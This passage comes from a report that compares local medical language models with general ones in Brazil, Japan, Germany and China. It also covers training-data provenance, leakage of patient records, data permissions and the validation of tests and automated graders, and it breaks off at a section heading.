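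The general models are also out of date, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer ones since the study appeared in May 2026. The lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 41 statements and 24 open questions, so a modestly better successor could erase it. But the Brazilian base model was already old when the team chose it, and a newer one might also have led to a higher score.

Two of the four authors work for Maritaca AI, which developed the Portuguese-language model Sabiá-4. The team has published its data, tests and model, so others can rerun the comparison against current rival models. The team acknowledges that its tests measure recall of guidelines and that health professionals have not yet tried the model in practice.

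### Eighteen models on Japanese consultations

*JHealthBench-L*, the test that doctors rewrote for Japan, fills some of these gaps because it includes newer general models and its questions do not come from any particular model's training text. The table gives the scores of 11 of the 18 models on the localised version, where the maximum is 1. The last column covers only the criteria that the researchers adapted to Japan's health system.

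| Model | Type | Overall | Japan-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General, proprietary | 0.627 | 0.679 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General, proprietary | 0.613 | 0.672 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | General, proprietary | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Weblab-MedLLM | Japanese medical training | 0.510 | 0.492 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General, proprietary | 0.490 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General, downloadable | 0.488 | 0.448 |
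| GPT-OSS-120B | Base of Weblab-MedLLM | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| Swallow-32B | Japanese training | 0.435 | 0.378 |
| Swallow-8B | Japanese training | 0.420 | 0.392 |
| Qwen3-32B | Base of Swallow-32B | 0.413 | 0.301 |
| Qwen3-8B | Base of Swallow-8B | 0.317 | 0.211 |

General models from American companies earned the three highest scores and also led on the Japan-specific criteria. The leading commercial models made fewer severe errors too. Hisada and colleagues counted 34 to 42 penalties of 8 to 10 points, the largest in the test, for the top commercial models and 74 to 95 for the smaller downloadable and Japanese ones.

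The Japanese models are probably much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so these rankings mix the effect of local training with that of size. Comparing each adapted model with its own base is a fairer measure of the effect of training. The Swallow models continue the pretraining of Qwen3 in Japanese and come in two versions at each size, one fine-tuned on examples and one with added reinforcement learning (the version in the table). At 8 billion parameters, the two versions met 17 and 18 percentage points more of the Japan-specific criteria than Qwen3 did. At 32 billion, the gains were only 6 and 8 points, and the 6-point gain was indistinguishable from zero.

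The small models probably had more to gain because they knew less about Japan beforehand. After the Japanese training, Swallow-8B scored higher on the Japan-specific criteria than Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size that had not had this training. This could considerably benefit a hospital with a single small graphics card. Swallow-32B, which also had the Japanese training, did no better than Swallow-8B on these criteria.

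Swallow was trained on general Japanese text, not specifically on medicine. Ordinary Japanese text apparently contains much of what a model needs to know about Japan's health system, such as the ambulance number or how screening works.

Medical training added much less in the only pair of models available to test it. Weblab-MedLLM's developers trained GPT-OSS-120B further on synthetic data from Japanese medical papers, textbooks, guidelines and examinations. The resulting model met 1.4 percentage points more of the Japan-specific criteria than its base, and the only clear improvement was in completeness, by 4.7 points. One pair of models, run in different software formats, isn't enough to establish whether Japanese medical training works. Weblab-MedLLM came fourth of the 18 models, ahead of every other downloadable model in the main comparison, though most of that performance was already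 present in its base. Its ranking is relevant to a hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company.

Training a model to reason before it answers raised scores almost as much as Japanese pretraining did. The research model LLM-jp-4 has two 8-billion-parameter versions, one with this training and one without. The reasoning version met 13.6 percentage points more of the Japan-specific criteria. It also wrote longer answers, which have more chances to meet a criterion, so some of the gain may come from length.

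### Why larger models gain less

German experiments show a similar pattern. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, filtered 7.3 million medical documents out of a German web collection and continued pretraining three models on them. They then merged each newly trained model with the original by interpolating between their parameters, to restore the ability to follow instructions. Average accuracy on four sets of German medical questions rose from 49.7% to 56.5% for Mistral-7B and from 59.1% to 65.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. For the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small, it rose only from 71.9% to 74.9%.

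Even after training, neither 7-billion-parameter model scored as high as the 24-billion-parameter model did without it, so a hospital with enough hardware would have gained more accuracy by choosing the larger model. The training also made the models wordier and more likely to mix languages. The tests are translations of English questions, some from American licensing examinations, so they measure medical knowledge in German but offer little evidence about knowledge of German guidelines.

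An automated grader rated the trained models more favorably than these accuracy figures would suggest. It chose the adapted Qwen model over the untrained Mistral-Small about 3.5 times as often after training as before. A follow-up, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why. The researchers tested eight Qwen models, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, at 18 points during training on the same German text. At each point, the models answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-5-mini compared their free-text answers with those of the original model.

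The grader's preference reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on the multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion. Only six models had usable figures for both measures, so the difference could be due to chance. But separate scores for different qualities of the answers showed a similar pattern, with clarity and helpfulness levelling off early while factual accuracy kept improving until the end. On 180 health conversations scored with doctors' rubrics, only two of the eight models finished above their starting point.

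A partly trained model can therefore write like a German doctor before its medical knowledge has improved much. Hospital staff who judge it by reading a few answers could make the same mistake as the grader. Where factual precision matters most, Doll and colleagues recommend adding retrieval from medical sources rather than relying on pretraining alone.

### The Chinese evidence for specialised models

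The strongest results in favour of specialised models come from China. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared MedGPT, a medical model from the Beijing company Medlinker, with five general models on 2,069 clinical questions in Chinese. Thirty-two doctors reviewed the questions, which covered 26 specialties. Seventeen of the 30 scoring criteria concerned safety, such as recognising an emergency or a dangerous combination of drugs, and the rest concerned quality of care.

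MedGPT scored 15.3% higher overall than the second-best model and 19.8% higher on safety. On fatal drug interactions it scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. The general models all did worse on safety than on quality of care, while MedGPT did well on both.

Nine of the authors, including the first, are employees of Medlinker. According to the paper, company staff helped build the test, ran the experiments and drafted the text. A company that helps decide what counts as a safe answer can easily end up with a test that suits its own model, though this doesn't make the results wrong. MedGPT's makers designed it with safety requirements in mind, while the general models ran with their default settings. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 structured instructions on 60 of the questions, its safety score rose significantly. A hospital could write similar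 instructions itself, so part of MedGPT's lead may not depend on medical training.

Some scores also look odd. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.06 on recognising critical illness, while every other model scored at least 0.51. A gap that large suggests a problem with the format of its answers or with the grading. DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, although this can't explain why MedGPT came first. The general models date from mid-2025 or earlier and all have successors.

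Ping An, a Chinese insurance and healthcare company, makes a similar claim for its medical model, which it trained on data from its own health services. It reports that the model scored 57.27 on the hardest part of OpenAI's HealthBench in April 2026, ahead of OpenAI's 42. The company has an obvious interest in the result. HealthBench is also an international test, so a high score doesn't show how well the model follows Chinese guidelines.

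Researchers who were not testing their own models have found smaller advantages or none. *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that on 600 questions from the 2023 Chinese licensing examination, the Chinese model Baichuan scored 86.7% and GPT-4o 83.8%, a difference of 17 questions. GPT-4o did best on the 28 questions about policy and ethics, so Baichuan's advantage did not come from knowing local rules. Four of the five Chinese models scored lower on those questions than on the rest of the examination. Twenty-eight questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results do not support the idea that a locally built model automatically knows local policy better.

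Baichuan has since released specialised medical models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, six of them medical, on up to 30 medical benchmarks. The medical models generally beat the general models they were built from, and the 32-billion-parameter Baichuan-M2 also beat some much larger general models. But the leading general models did best overall. On open-ended tasks, Baichuan-M3 came third, behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), which scored 38 models on their answers to online medical consultations, GPT-5.2 also finished well ahead of the best specialised model, which was also from Baichuan.

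Specialised products can still outperform general models. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), American doctors compared answers to real clinical questions without knowing which system had written them, and rated a specialised tool called OE above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 for accuracy, usefulness and sources. An earlier study had found the opposite. The paper attributes the result to extensive engineering and customisation for a particular group of users, which is broader than training on medical text. A builder may therefore gain more by improving a tool's sources and its fit with doctors' work than by changing the model's parameters.

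### When size, retrieval or local training matters most

General reasoning ability seems to matter most for diagnosis. On the Portuguese case reports used by Souza and colleagues, the general reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 54.1% of diagnoses correct, close to o3-mini, while the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 got 43.4% and the medical model MedGemma 40.1%. The models were much closer on treatment plans. Sabiá-4 was also the least selective in recommending tests, proposing an average of 19 per patient. The published cases listed between six and seven, and o3-mini proposed between five and six. Ordering three times as many tests would be expensive for a public hospital even if the diagnoses were correct.

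Sabiá-4's makers trained it on Portuguese text, including Brazilian law, but not specifically on clinical guidelines, so its results don't count against the approach of Abonizio and colleagues. The results do suggest that local knowledge can't replace the ability to work through a case. A hospital that mainly wants help with diagnosis should start with the strongest general model its privacy rules and hardware allow.

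Retrieval is the better starting point when the answer is written down, such as a dose, a referral rule or a reimbursement condition. It can also compensate for a model being much smaller. On the Brazilian statements, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model with embedding search scored 8.6 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro without search. Retrieval is also easier to keep up to date. Whenever a guideline changes, a trained model needs new synthetic text, another round of training and a check that it no longer recalls the old rule.

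Local training helps most when the model has to be small or its base is weak in the language, as in the Swedish experiments with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The benefit may not last. On the Japanese test, the general model Qwen3.8-27B scored higher than Swallow-32B, both overall and on the Japan-specific criteria, although Swallow-32B is larger and had Japanese training on top of an earlier Qwen model. A base model's successor may overtake an adapted version within a release or two, so builders have to expect to repeat the training to keep up.

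The halving of errors in Brazil is the best argument for training a model that already has retrieval. But that result comes from one old base model, and nobody has shown that a current leading model would gain as much. Before paying for training, a builder can give the guidelines to the best general model it can get, ask the same questions and count the remaining errors. Local training can fix only those errors, and some of them may come from retrieving the wrong passage.

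## Where does the training data come from, and why does it matter?

Suppose the Brazilian model gives a doctor an interval of six months for repeating a blood test, but the ministry's guideline sets it at three. The base model may have learned the longer interval from text about another country's medical practice. The guideline in the training set may have been an old version, or a language model may have changed the number while rewriting it. A person who checked the training answers may also have approved a wrong one. The doctor sees the same answer in every case, but each cause needs a different repair. To find the cause, an assessor needs the model's provenance, which is the record of where its data came from and how it was handled.

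### The base model

The Brazilian model is built on Qwen2.5-14B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released without its training text, as is the case for most downloadable models. If the base model learned medical practices from other countries, they will tend to reappear on topics where there was little local training data. For instance, an otherwise Brazilian answer might include an American clinical threshold.

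An assessor can't inspect unpublished training text, but can ask the base model a question that the tuned model got wrong. If the base model gives the same wrong answer, the error probably predates the local training. This test works only if the builder recorded the exact version of the base model and kept a copy.

A medical model's developer may not even name the base model. In a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of a second US House committee warn that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They also write that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and copy their abilities. If so, a Chinese base model may reflect some American medical practice. That would fit DeepSeek R1's tendency to favor American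 guidelines, although shared English training text would explain it equally well.

### The official documents

The Brazilian guidelines are close to an ideal source for a builder, since they come from one ministry and anyone can read them. But the team cut each guideline off at 120,000 characters. Slightly more than half were kept whole, while the longest, at more than 915,000 characters, lost about 87% of its text. Abonizio and colleagues say, plausibly, that the opening parts contain the diagnostic criteria, treatments and monitoring rules. However, they report no check of what the cut removed, and a long guideline could well cover children, pregnancy or kidney failure only near the end.

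A cut like this produces gaps more than obvious errors. When a question concerns a rule that was cut, the model relies on its base model's training and answers just as fluently. A list of the files, showing each one's length before and after the cut and which headings were removed, would show an assessor where to look. Anyone could compile that list for Brazil, because the ministry publishes the originals and the team has published its extracts.

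Guidelines also go out of date, and further training doesn't necessarily remove what a model learned from an old version. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave the medical model Meditron-7B the openings of passages from its pretraining data and recorded which ones it continued word for word for at least 50 tokens. They repeated the test after fine-tuning the model on medical questions. The models before and after fine-tuning shared 72% of their memorised guideline passages when the openings were short, and 87% when they were long. Li and colleagues did not train the model on a newer edition of the same guideline, which might overwrite the old text better than unrelated questions do. A builder should record the version and date of every document, and keep a set of questions whose old answers are now wrong.

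A label such as "clinical guidelines" is a poor substitute for a list of sources, because a hospital that knew only the label would not expect some of the text it covers. Meditron's developers gave that name to one of their collections, and Li and colleagues read 400 passages that the model had reproduced from it. In 192 of them, the model repeated a disclaimer from the medical website WikiDoc stating that its content is educational and not meant for delivering healthcare.

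People could also plant false documents in a public collection. Recording each file's source and a digital fingerprint of its contents makes later tampering easier to detect, but it can't reveal that a source was false from the start.

### Text that language models wrote

The Brazilian model trained only on what three OpenAI models and one Qwen model had written about the guidelines, not on the guidelines themselves. The team instructed these models to keep the clinical content and key numbers, but no single text can have kept everything, because the average guideline was about 30,000 tokens long after the cut and the average synthetic document has about 3,900. The team then cut training sequences at 4,096 tokens, which is less than the average length of the texts from Qwen3-235B (4,551).

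The method relies on repetition to make up for this. Each guideline has 80 or 120 synthetic texts, so a detail missing from one may appear in others, and a mistake in a single text has little influence. A mistake that a generator makes every time is more dangerous. It might misread a dosing table that lost its columns when the team extracted the text from a PDF, or replace a Brazilian criterion with an American one that was more common in its own training data. The trained model could then give the same wrong figure however the doctor worded the question.

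The paper doesn't mention any clinician reading the synthetic texts, and its tests might not catch a mistake in them. OpenAI models also wrote the true-or-false statements and marked the open answers. If the models share a misreading, it could enter both the training text and the answer key, and the tests would then count the wrong answer as correct.

An assessor can trace a wrong dose only if each synthetic text is labelled with the name and version of its source guideline, the model that wrote it and the instructions given to that model. A program could then compare every number and drug name with the guideline, and clinicians could review the mismatches. Translated training questions also need to be linked to their originals. The Brazilian team has published its synthetic texts, so others could still compare them with the source guidelines.

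### The people who correct the answers

Training sets often keep only the final answer, with no record of who checked it or what they changed. In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) propose keeping that history. Working mainly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, they built a Chinese medical model from Qwen3-32B. Each question in its main training set comes with an answer, written reasoning and a record of the doctors' scores, edits and the outcome of any dispute. The doctors gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for medical accuracy, structure of the reasoning, completeness, terminology and clinical value.

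The team began with 362,130 items and kept 311,088. Over two months, 160 doctors from 14 specialties reviewed the items. DeepSeek-R1 also answered each question up to five times, and the 6.4% that it got wrong every time went to an expert panel. This should catch many faulty questions, but not those where DeepSeek-R1 makes the same mistake as the answer key. The paper puts removals at 3%, but its totals imply 14%.

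The pace raises doubts about how closely the doctors read. At least two licensed clinicians approved every item the team kept, which comes to about 3,900 approvals per doctor, or roughly 90 per working day. Almost half of the reviewers were residents in their first two years. The reviewers gave the middle mark to about 94% of the items for the structure of the reasoning and about 95% for completeness. Ding and colleagues conclude that the scores show where the data needs improvement. The scores may do so for the collection as a whole, but they vary too little to be much help in finding the weak items.

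The finished model averaged 79.6% on Chinese medical examinations, compared with 77.7% for the base model. The gains were much larger on tests of medical safety (from 65.3 to 81.3) and medical ethics (from 64.7 to 80.7), but the team's training material had the same number of safety and ethics categories as the tests, so the training may have closely matched them. Two senior clinicians and a pharmacist compared the model's answers on 30 constructed medication cases with those of five junior doctors. They found no clear difference in correctness and rated the model higher on medication safety, agreement with guidelines and usefulness.

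These results concern the model and give little evidence of the records' value, because the team did not train a second model on the same questions without the doctors' review, or test whether an assessor could find a fault faster with the records than without them. The records show how doctors approved a dose, but not which guideline it came from. An assessor would need both, because if the model gives the same outdated advice throughout one specialty, the cause could be an old document or a group of reviewers who all learned the old rule.

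### Exam questions in the training data

Contamination, meaning test questions that appear in the training data, can enter through the base model, the local documents or the synthetic text. It mainly inflates the test score, because the model does better on questions it has seen than on new ones. A hospital may then trust the model too much.

Li and colleagues looked for signs of this by removing answer options from multiple-choice questions and checking whether models reproduced them exactly. Medical knowledge helps little here, because most options are wrong answers that an examiner made up. On the MedQA collection, the original LLaMA model restored 2.8% of the options. Its fine-tuning data is public and does not include these questions. Llama 3, whose fine-tuning data Meta has not released, restored 6.5%, and a medical version fine-tuned on questions from the collection restored 15.0%.

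OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B restored 14.2% before Li and colleagues had trained it. It may have already seen the questions, or a stronger model may be better at guessing plausible options. Japan's Weblab-MedLLM is built on a larger model from the same family, so the developer of a national model could inherit contamination without knowing it.

Several builders in Seoul and Tokyo quote examination scores above 90%. These scores would be more convincing if the builders searched their own training text for the exam questions and published the results. The search has to include translations, because a Japanese or Korean question may appear in the training text in English. If a base model's training data is undisclosed, nobody outside the company that made it can search it, so a better safeguard is to use a test written after every component of the model was built.

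### What a model can repeat about patients

Guidelines describe what should happen, whereas patient records show how doctors write, what they abbreviate and which treatments they choose. Training on records can also improve a model's accuracy. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, after which its first diagnosis was correct in 54.8% of cases, up from 48.6%.

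The same model reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information from those records, including 901 names. An automatic detector found these, and people confirmed them. When the researchers read 200 outputs that overlapped with the records, they found 30 identifiers that the detector had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of drug use. Software that strips out names and dates before training would therefore leave a good deal of sensitive information in the records. Shorter training would have been an imperfect remedy, because in a second model copying had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy peaked at the seventh.

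That test assumes the person asking already has part of the record. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) measured what someone could learn with less. They continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes from American family practices, without removing names, and then had it write notes about patients in the training data. Given only facts such as age, sex and occupation, the model copied about 5% of its text from the patient's real notes. When they gave it the details on an appointment reminder (the patient's name and date of birth, the visit date, the doctor and the practice), 95.9% of the generated notes contained a passage copied word for word, and these notes drew on almost three of the patient's real notes on average.

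Some of the copying was harmless, since 36% of the copied tokens were standard phrases. But the generated notes also revealed diagnoses. Ronaghi and colleagues measured how well the notes distinguished patients with a condition from patients without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The notes scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. For similar patients whose records were not in the training data, the scores were only about 0.62 and 0.50, so the model was mostly recalling the diagnoses rather than inferring them. These scores exclude generated notes that did not mention the condition.

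The set-up was close to a worst case. The notes were identifiable, every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the model had not been further trained as a chatbot, although that training might have made it less likely to continue a note. The study shows that such leaks can happen, but other models may leak far less.

A model that correctly predicts a sensitive fact about a patient may have inferred it rather than memorized it from the training data. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model trained on coded, de-identified hospital records. It often predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, which a doctor might also infer. It also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old when given little more than a history of falls, which is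 a stronger sign of memorization. To tell memorization from inference, an assessor needs a list of the patients in the training data and a matched group of patients outside it.

The training method also affects the privacy risk. In a general study, *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), an attack identified 83% of the training examples after full fine-tuning, but only 1.5% when training changed just small correction tables, as in the Turkish project. But in Brazil, a model trained this way learned less about the guidelines, so a builder may have to accept a less knowledgeable model in exchange for more privacy.

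### Permission to use the records

Even if a model leaks none of its training data, its builders may have trained it on records they had no permission to use. This problem arose in 2025 with England's Foresight project, in which researchers at two London universities were training a model to predict patients' future health from the de-identified records of about 57 million people. King's College London, one of the two universities, said the model and the data remained under the strict control of the National Health Service (NHS).

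NHS England paused the project in June 2025. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that a joint committee of the two main bodies representing family doctors said it had not known the model was being trained on data collected for Covid-19 research. The Royal College of General Practitioners, or RCGP (2025), wanted assurance that nobody was using the data beyond its scope, and the committee asked NHS England to refer itself to the data protection regulator. The campaign group medConfidential (2025) then made its own complaint, arguing that the dataset, which holds the coded medical history of every patient who has not opted out, was for Covid-19 purposes only. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still described the project as paused in July 2026.

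The secure computing environment reduced the risk of a leak, but it did not permit uses beyond the purpose for which doctors had supplied the data. Developers have to settle the purpose before training because they can't simply delete one patient's data from a finished model. A useful record would state, for each dataset, who allowed its use, for what purpose, and how patients could refuse. For example, an ethics board approved the work by Ronaghi and colleagues and waived individual consent.

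The European Union's European Health Data Space regulation sets a common procedure for such cases. From March 2029, for most kinds of data, researchers and companies will be able to apply to a national body for a permit to use health records for listed purposes, which include training and testing AI. Patients don't have to consent, but they can opt out without giving a reason. An opt-out covers only permits issued after it, so it will not remove a patient's data from an existing model. Permit holders work in a secure environment and may take out only non-personal data. Exporting a model that has memorised parts of patients' records may break this rule, because its parameters may contain those parts. Running a test like that of Ronaghi and colleagues before export would reduce this risk.

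### What independence means on a foreign base

Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that Foresight, though a national project, used Meta's Llama 2. Brazil's model and most of the University of Tokyo's are also built on foreign base models. A country in this position controls the local documents, the corrections and the computers, but a foreign company chose the training data for the base model, which supplies most of the final model's abilities.

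This matters more for maintenance than for privacy, because a hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines without contacting the model's maker. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that even the House chairmen, who want the United States to build its own alternatives, accept that running Chinese models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. They are more worried about behaviour that ordinary evaluations may miss and about how hard the models are to replace.

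Their examples are the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and a coding tool, but a hospital would face some of the same difficulties. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. A hospital would also have to repeat its clinical tests. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb has a commercial agreement with the Chinese developers. A hospital that downloads a free model on the same terms has no supplier with a duty to warn it of a fault or repair one.

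Access to the next version is less certain than access to the current one. The chairmen note that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. On 16 October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. This exemption does not help a hospital that must keep patient data in the building, because those routes send the data out.

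The draft's immediate effect is probably small, because it exempts technology that is already public, which should include the Qwen versions used in Brazil and Japan, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed the registration needed to release models openly for overseas use. Medical models could face a stricter rule. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data", which might include large collections of patient records. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the final list may differ.

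Japan's National Institute of Informatics avoids much of this by using Japanese base models with disclosed training data, but few countries have such models. Most can more realistically aim to be able to switch base models. If a builder keeps its guidelines, synthetic texts and doctors' corrections, with a record of each, it can use them to train a model from another country and then repeat the same tests. Otherwise, with only the finished parameters, it would have to collect everything again.

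## What can be tested before patients are involved?

Builders have to retest a medical model after they change its base model or replace a guideline. They can do most of this before anyone acts on the model's advice, using five main kinds of test.

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| National licensing exam | The model knows a broad range of medicine in the local language | Whether it can use that knowledge when nobody has sorted the facts into a question with options |
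| Guideline recall | It knows the content of particular local documents | Whether it picks the right guideline for a patient and notices exceptions |
| Localised consultations scored by rubric | Its written advice covers the points local doctors thought important | Errors the writers of the rubric did not foresee |
| Retrospective patient records | It can handle local notes, abbreviations and missing information | Whether its advice would have improved anyone's care |
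| Silent running | It works with the hospital's live data and current mix of patients | How doctors and patients would respond to its output |

Each test is closer to real care than the one before, but the later tests don't replace the earlier ones. For example, an exam can cover rare diseases that may not come up at a hospital during months of silent running.

### From exam questions to live cases

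Exam scores are a poor predictor of how well a model does hospital work. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 downloadable models on the Chinese licensing exam and nine other tasks, using clinical data from a partner hospital. Qwen3-235B had the highest exam score (93.2%) and scored 94.2% on filling in clinical forms, but it scored 37.0% on correcting errors in documents and 26.6% on tumour staging (working out how far a cancer has spread). No other model did better at staging. Seed-OSS-36B, a much smaller model, had almost the same exam score (93.0%) but scored 60.8% on correcting documents, so the exam could not have helped a hospital choose between the two for that task.

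Li and colleagues, most of whom work for a hospital software company, also conclude that medical fine-tuning often weakens a model on quality-control tasks. Their figures give little support for this. They compared two medical models with the general models they came from, and both medical models scored at least as high as the general ones on both quality-control tasks.

A hospital can test a model on its own patient records without risk to the patients. But a record shows what the doctor decided, which may have been wrong. Testers also have to remove everything written after the point when the model would have been consulted, because a discharge summary, for example, usually reveals the diagnosis.

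The choice of records matters as much. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) criticises one evaluation from which staff had removed emergencies and unusual cases, and another limited to visits about a single problem with a fairly clear diagnosis. A model could do well in both evaluations and still handle the excluded patients badly.

Tests during live care are rare. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026) reviewed 46 papers on language technology for emergency departments. Twenty-four used retrospective records, 21 used simulated or synthetic data, and only one collected data alongside live care. In 35 of the papers, no clinician or other person judged the output.

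Simulated patients are a cheap substitute for real ones, but the scores can misstate how much a model has improved. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) compared a model before and after training, in automated tests and in consultations where psychiatrists played the patients. The automated tests showed the correct direction of change in every clinical category, but not the correct size. A developer could therefore use such a test to choose between two versions of a model, but not to promise a hospital a particular improvement.

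Silent running is the test closest to real use. *STEP* (2026), a paper on software for examining tissue samples, describes it as running a fixed version of the system on live cases while hiding its output from clinicians. This can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such as data that arrive too late for the result to be useful. A review cited in *STEP* found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

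A chat assistant is harder to run silently than an image program. The image program can process every new slide automatically, but a chat assistant needs typed questions, and few doctors will type them if they get no answers. A hospital would have to use questions that staff already send to someone else, such as the pharmacist on call.

### Why one score cannot stand for all uses

In *MLB*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 22 sets of Chinese medical questions and tasks. Most of the team work for the technology company Ant Group. Three hundred doctors helped to review the material. The best model overall, Kimi-K2-Instruct, scored 87.8% on understanding medical records, which mostly meant extracting information such as symptoms and drugs. It scored 61.3% on patient-facing tasks, such as explaining test reports, giving instructions about medicines and directing patients to the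 right department.

Part of this drop comes from the scoring. Most extraction tasks were scored with F1, which gives partial credit by combining the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. If a record mentions ten symptoms and the model lists eight of them plus two that the record doesn't mention, F1 is 0.8.

To pass a patient-facing multiple-choice question, the model had to answer it correctly three times, with the options in a different order each time. A model that is right 85% of the time and makes its mistakes independently would pass only 61% (0.85³) of such questions. Kimi's accuracy on a single attempt could therefore have been from 61% to about 85%. He et al. also selected questions to reach a set mix of difficulty, so neither score estimates how often the model would be right in a hospital.

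Comparing models on the same task avoids the problem of unequal scales. Qwen3-235B ranked seventh of ten on the overall average, but first on tasks that support doctors, such as suggesting tests and drafting records (79.0%), and last on patient-facing tasks (32.6%). A hospital would have missed the best model for supporting doctors if it chose by the average, and could have given patients the worst model if it chose by the doctors' tasks.

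An overall score also does not show what kinds of mistakes a model makes. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (2026) sorted the mistakes of ten models on MedBench, a Chinese testing platform. The models, tested between June and December 2024, averaged 86% accuracy on medical knowledge and 80% on safety and ethics. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, the models scored 0.94 out of 1 for consistency on knowledge questions but 0.79 on safety and ethics. A model that changes its answer about a dangerous drug combination when the options are reordered is not dependable, even if its first answer was correct.

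Omissions were the most common error in free-text answers, at 39.7% of all errors. In complex reasoning, they made up 858 of 891 errors (96.3%). The study's abstract calls this share of errors an omission rate, which could be misread to mean that nearly every answer left something out. The study also gives 891 as the total number of answers in that category, which cannot be right if the models answered 72% correctly.

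The seriousness of an omission depends on what the model is used for. In one of the study's examples, a model listed most of the expected signs of intestinal tuberculosis but left out anaemia. This would hardly matter in a general leaflet. But a patient could die if a drug-advice tool made the same type of error and listed only six of seven dangerous interactions.

### How researchers validate an automated grader

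Most large tests of written advice depend on an automated grader, because doctors cannot read tens of thousands of answers. Researchers validate the grader by asking doctors to judge a sample of the same answers and measuring how often their verdicts match the grader's.

For *JHealthBench-L*, the test that doctors localised for Japan, two doctors independently judged whether one answer to each consultation met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria. About half of the criteria were met, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.756 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.51. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.51 is only moderate.

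The group that settled objections to the rubrics also settled these disagreements, which produced a standard set of 997 verdicts. Hisada and colleagues tested nine grader set-ups against this set and chose Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched off. It reached a kappa of 0.70, equivalent to about 85% agreement. It did as well as Claude Opus 5.5, and a hospital could run it on its own machine.

One kappa measures the grader's agreement with a settled standard and the other measures doctors' agreement with each other, so comparing them doesn't show that the grader judges better than doctors do. Two doctors who are each right 87% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, will agree only 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²), so agreement between doctors can be low even when each doctor is fairly accurate.

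Both doctors scored slightly higher than the grader against the same standard, with F1 scores of 0.858 and 0.898 compared with 0.851. This comparison favours the doctors because their verdicts helped form the standard. In a separate, fairer check on 52 of the original English consultations, the graders agreed with individual doctors less (0.667 to 0.674) than the doctors agreed with each other (0.728).

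The validation supports using the grader to compare average scores over many Japanese consultations. Its score for a single consultation is much less reliable, differing from the doctors' by 0.14 on average, where full marks are 1. The validation also used answers only from leading American models. A smaller Japanese model may make different mistakes, and nobody has checked how well the grader recognises them.

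A builder can also train a model to grade answers. For *MLB*, two copies of GPT-4o scored each free-text answer, and a doctor decided whenever their scores differed by more than a quarter of the scale. The team then trained Qwen3-14B on 19,000 of the doctors' scoring decisions. On disputed answers not used in training, its agreement with the doctors (kappa) rose from 0.42 to 0.81, while GPT-5 without this training reached 0.38.

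A weakness of this method is that doctors saw only the answers on which the graders disagreed. The graders were two copies of one model, so they will often make the same mistake, and no doctor reviewed the answer when they did. A hospital that adopts the method should also have doctors check a random sample of the answers on which the graders agreed.

### Dangerous errors that leave the score unchanged

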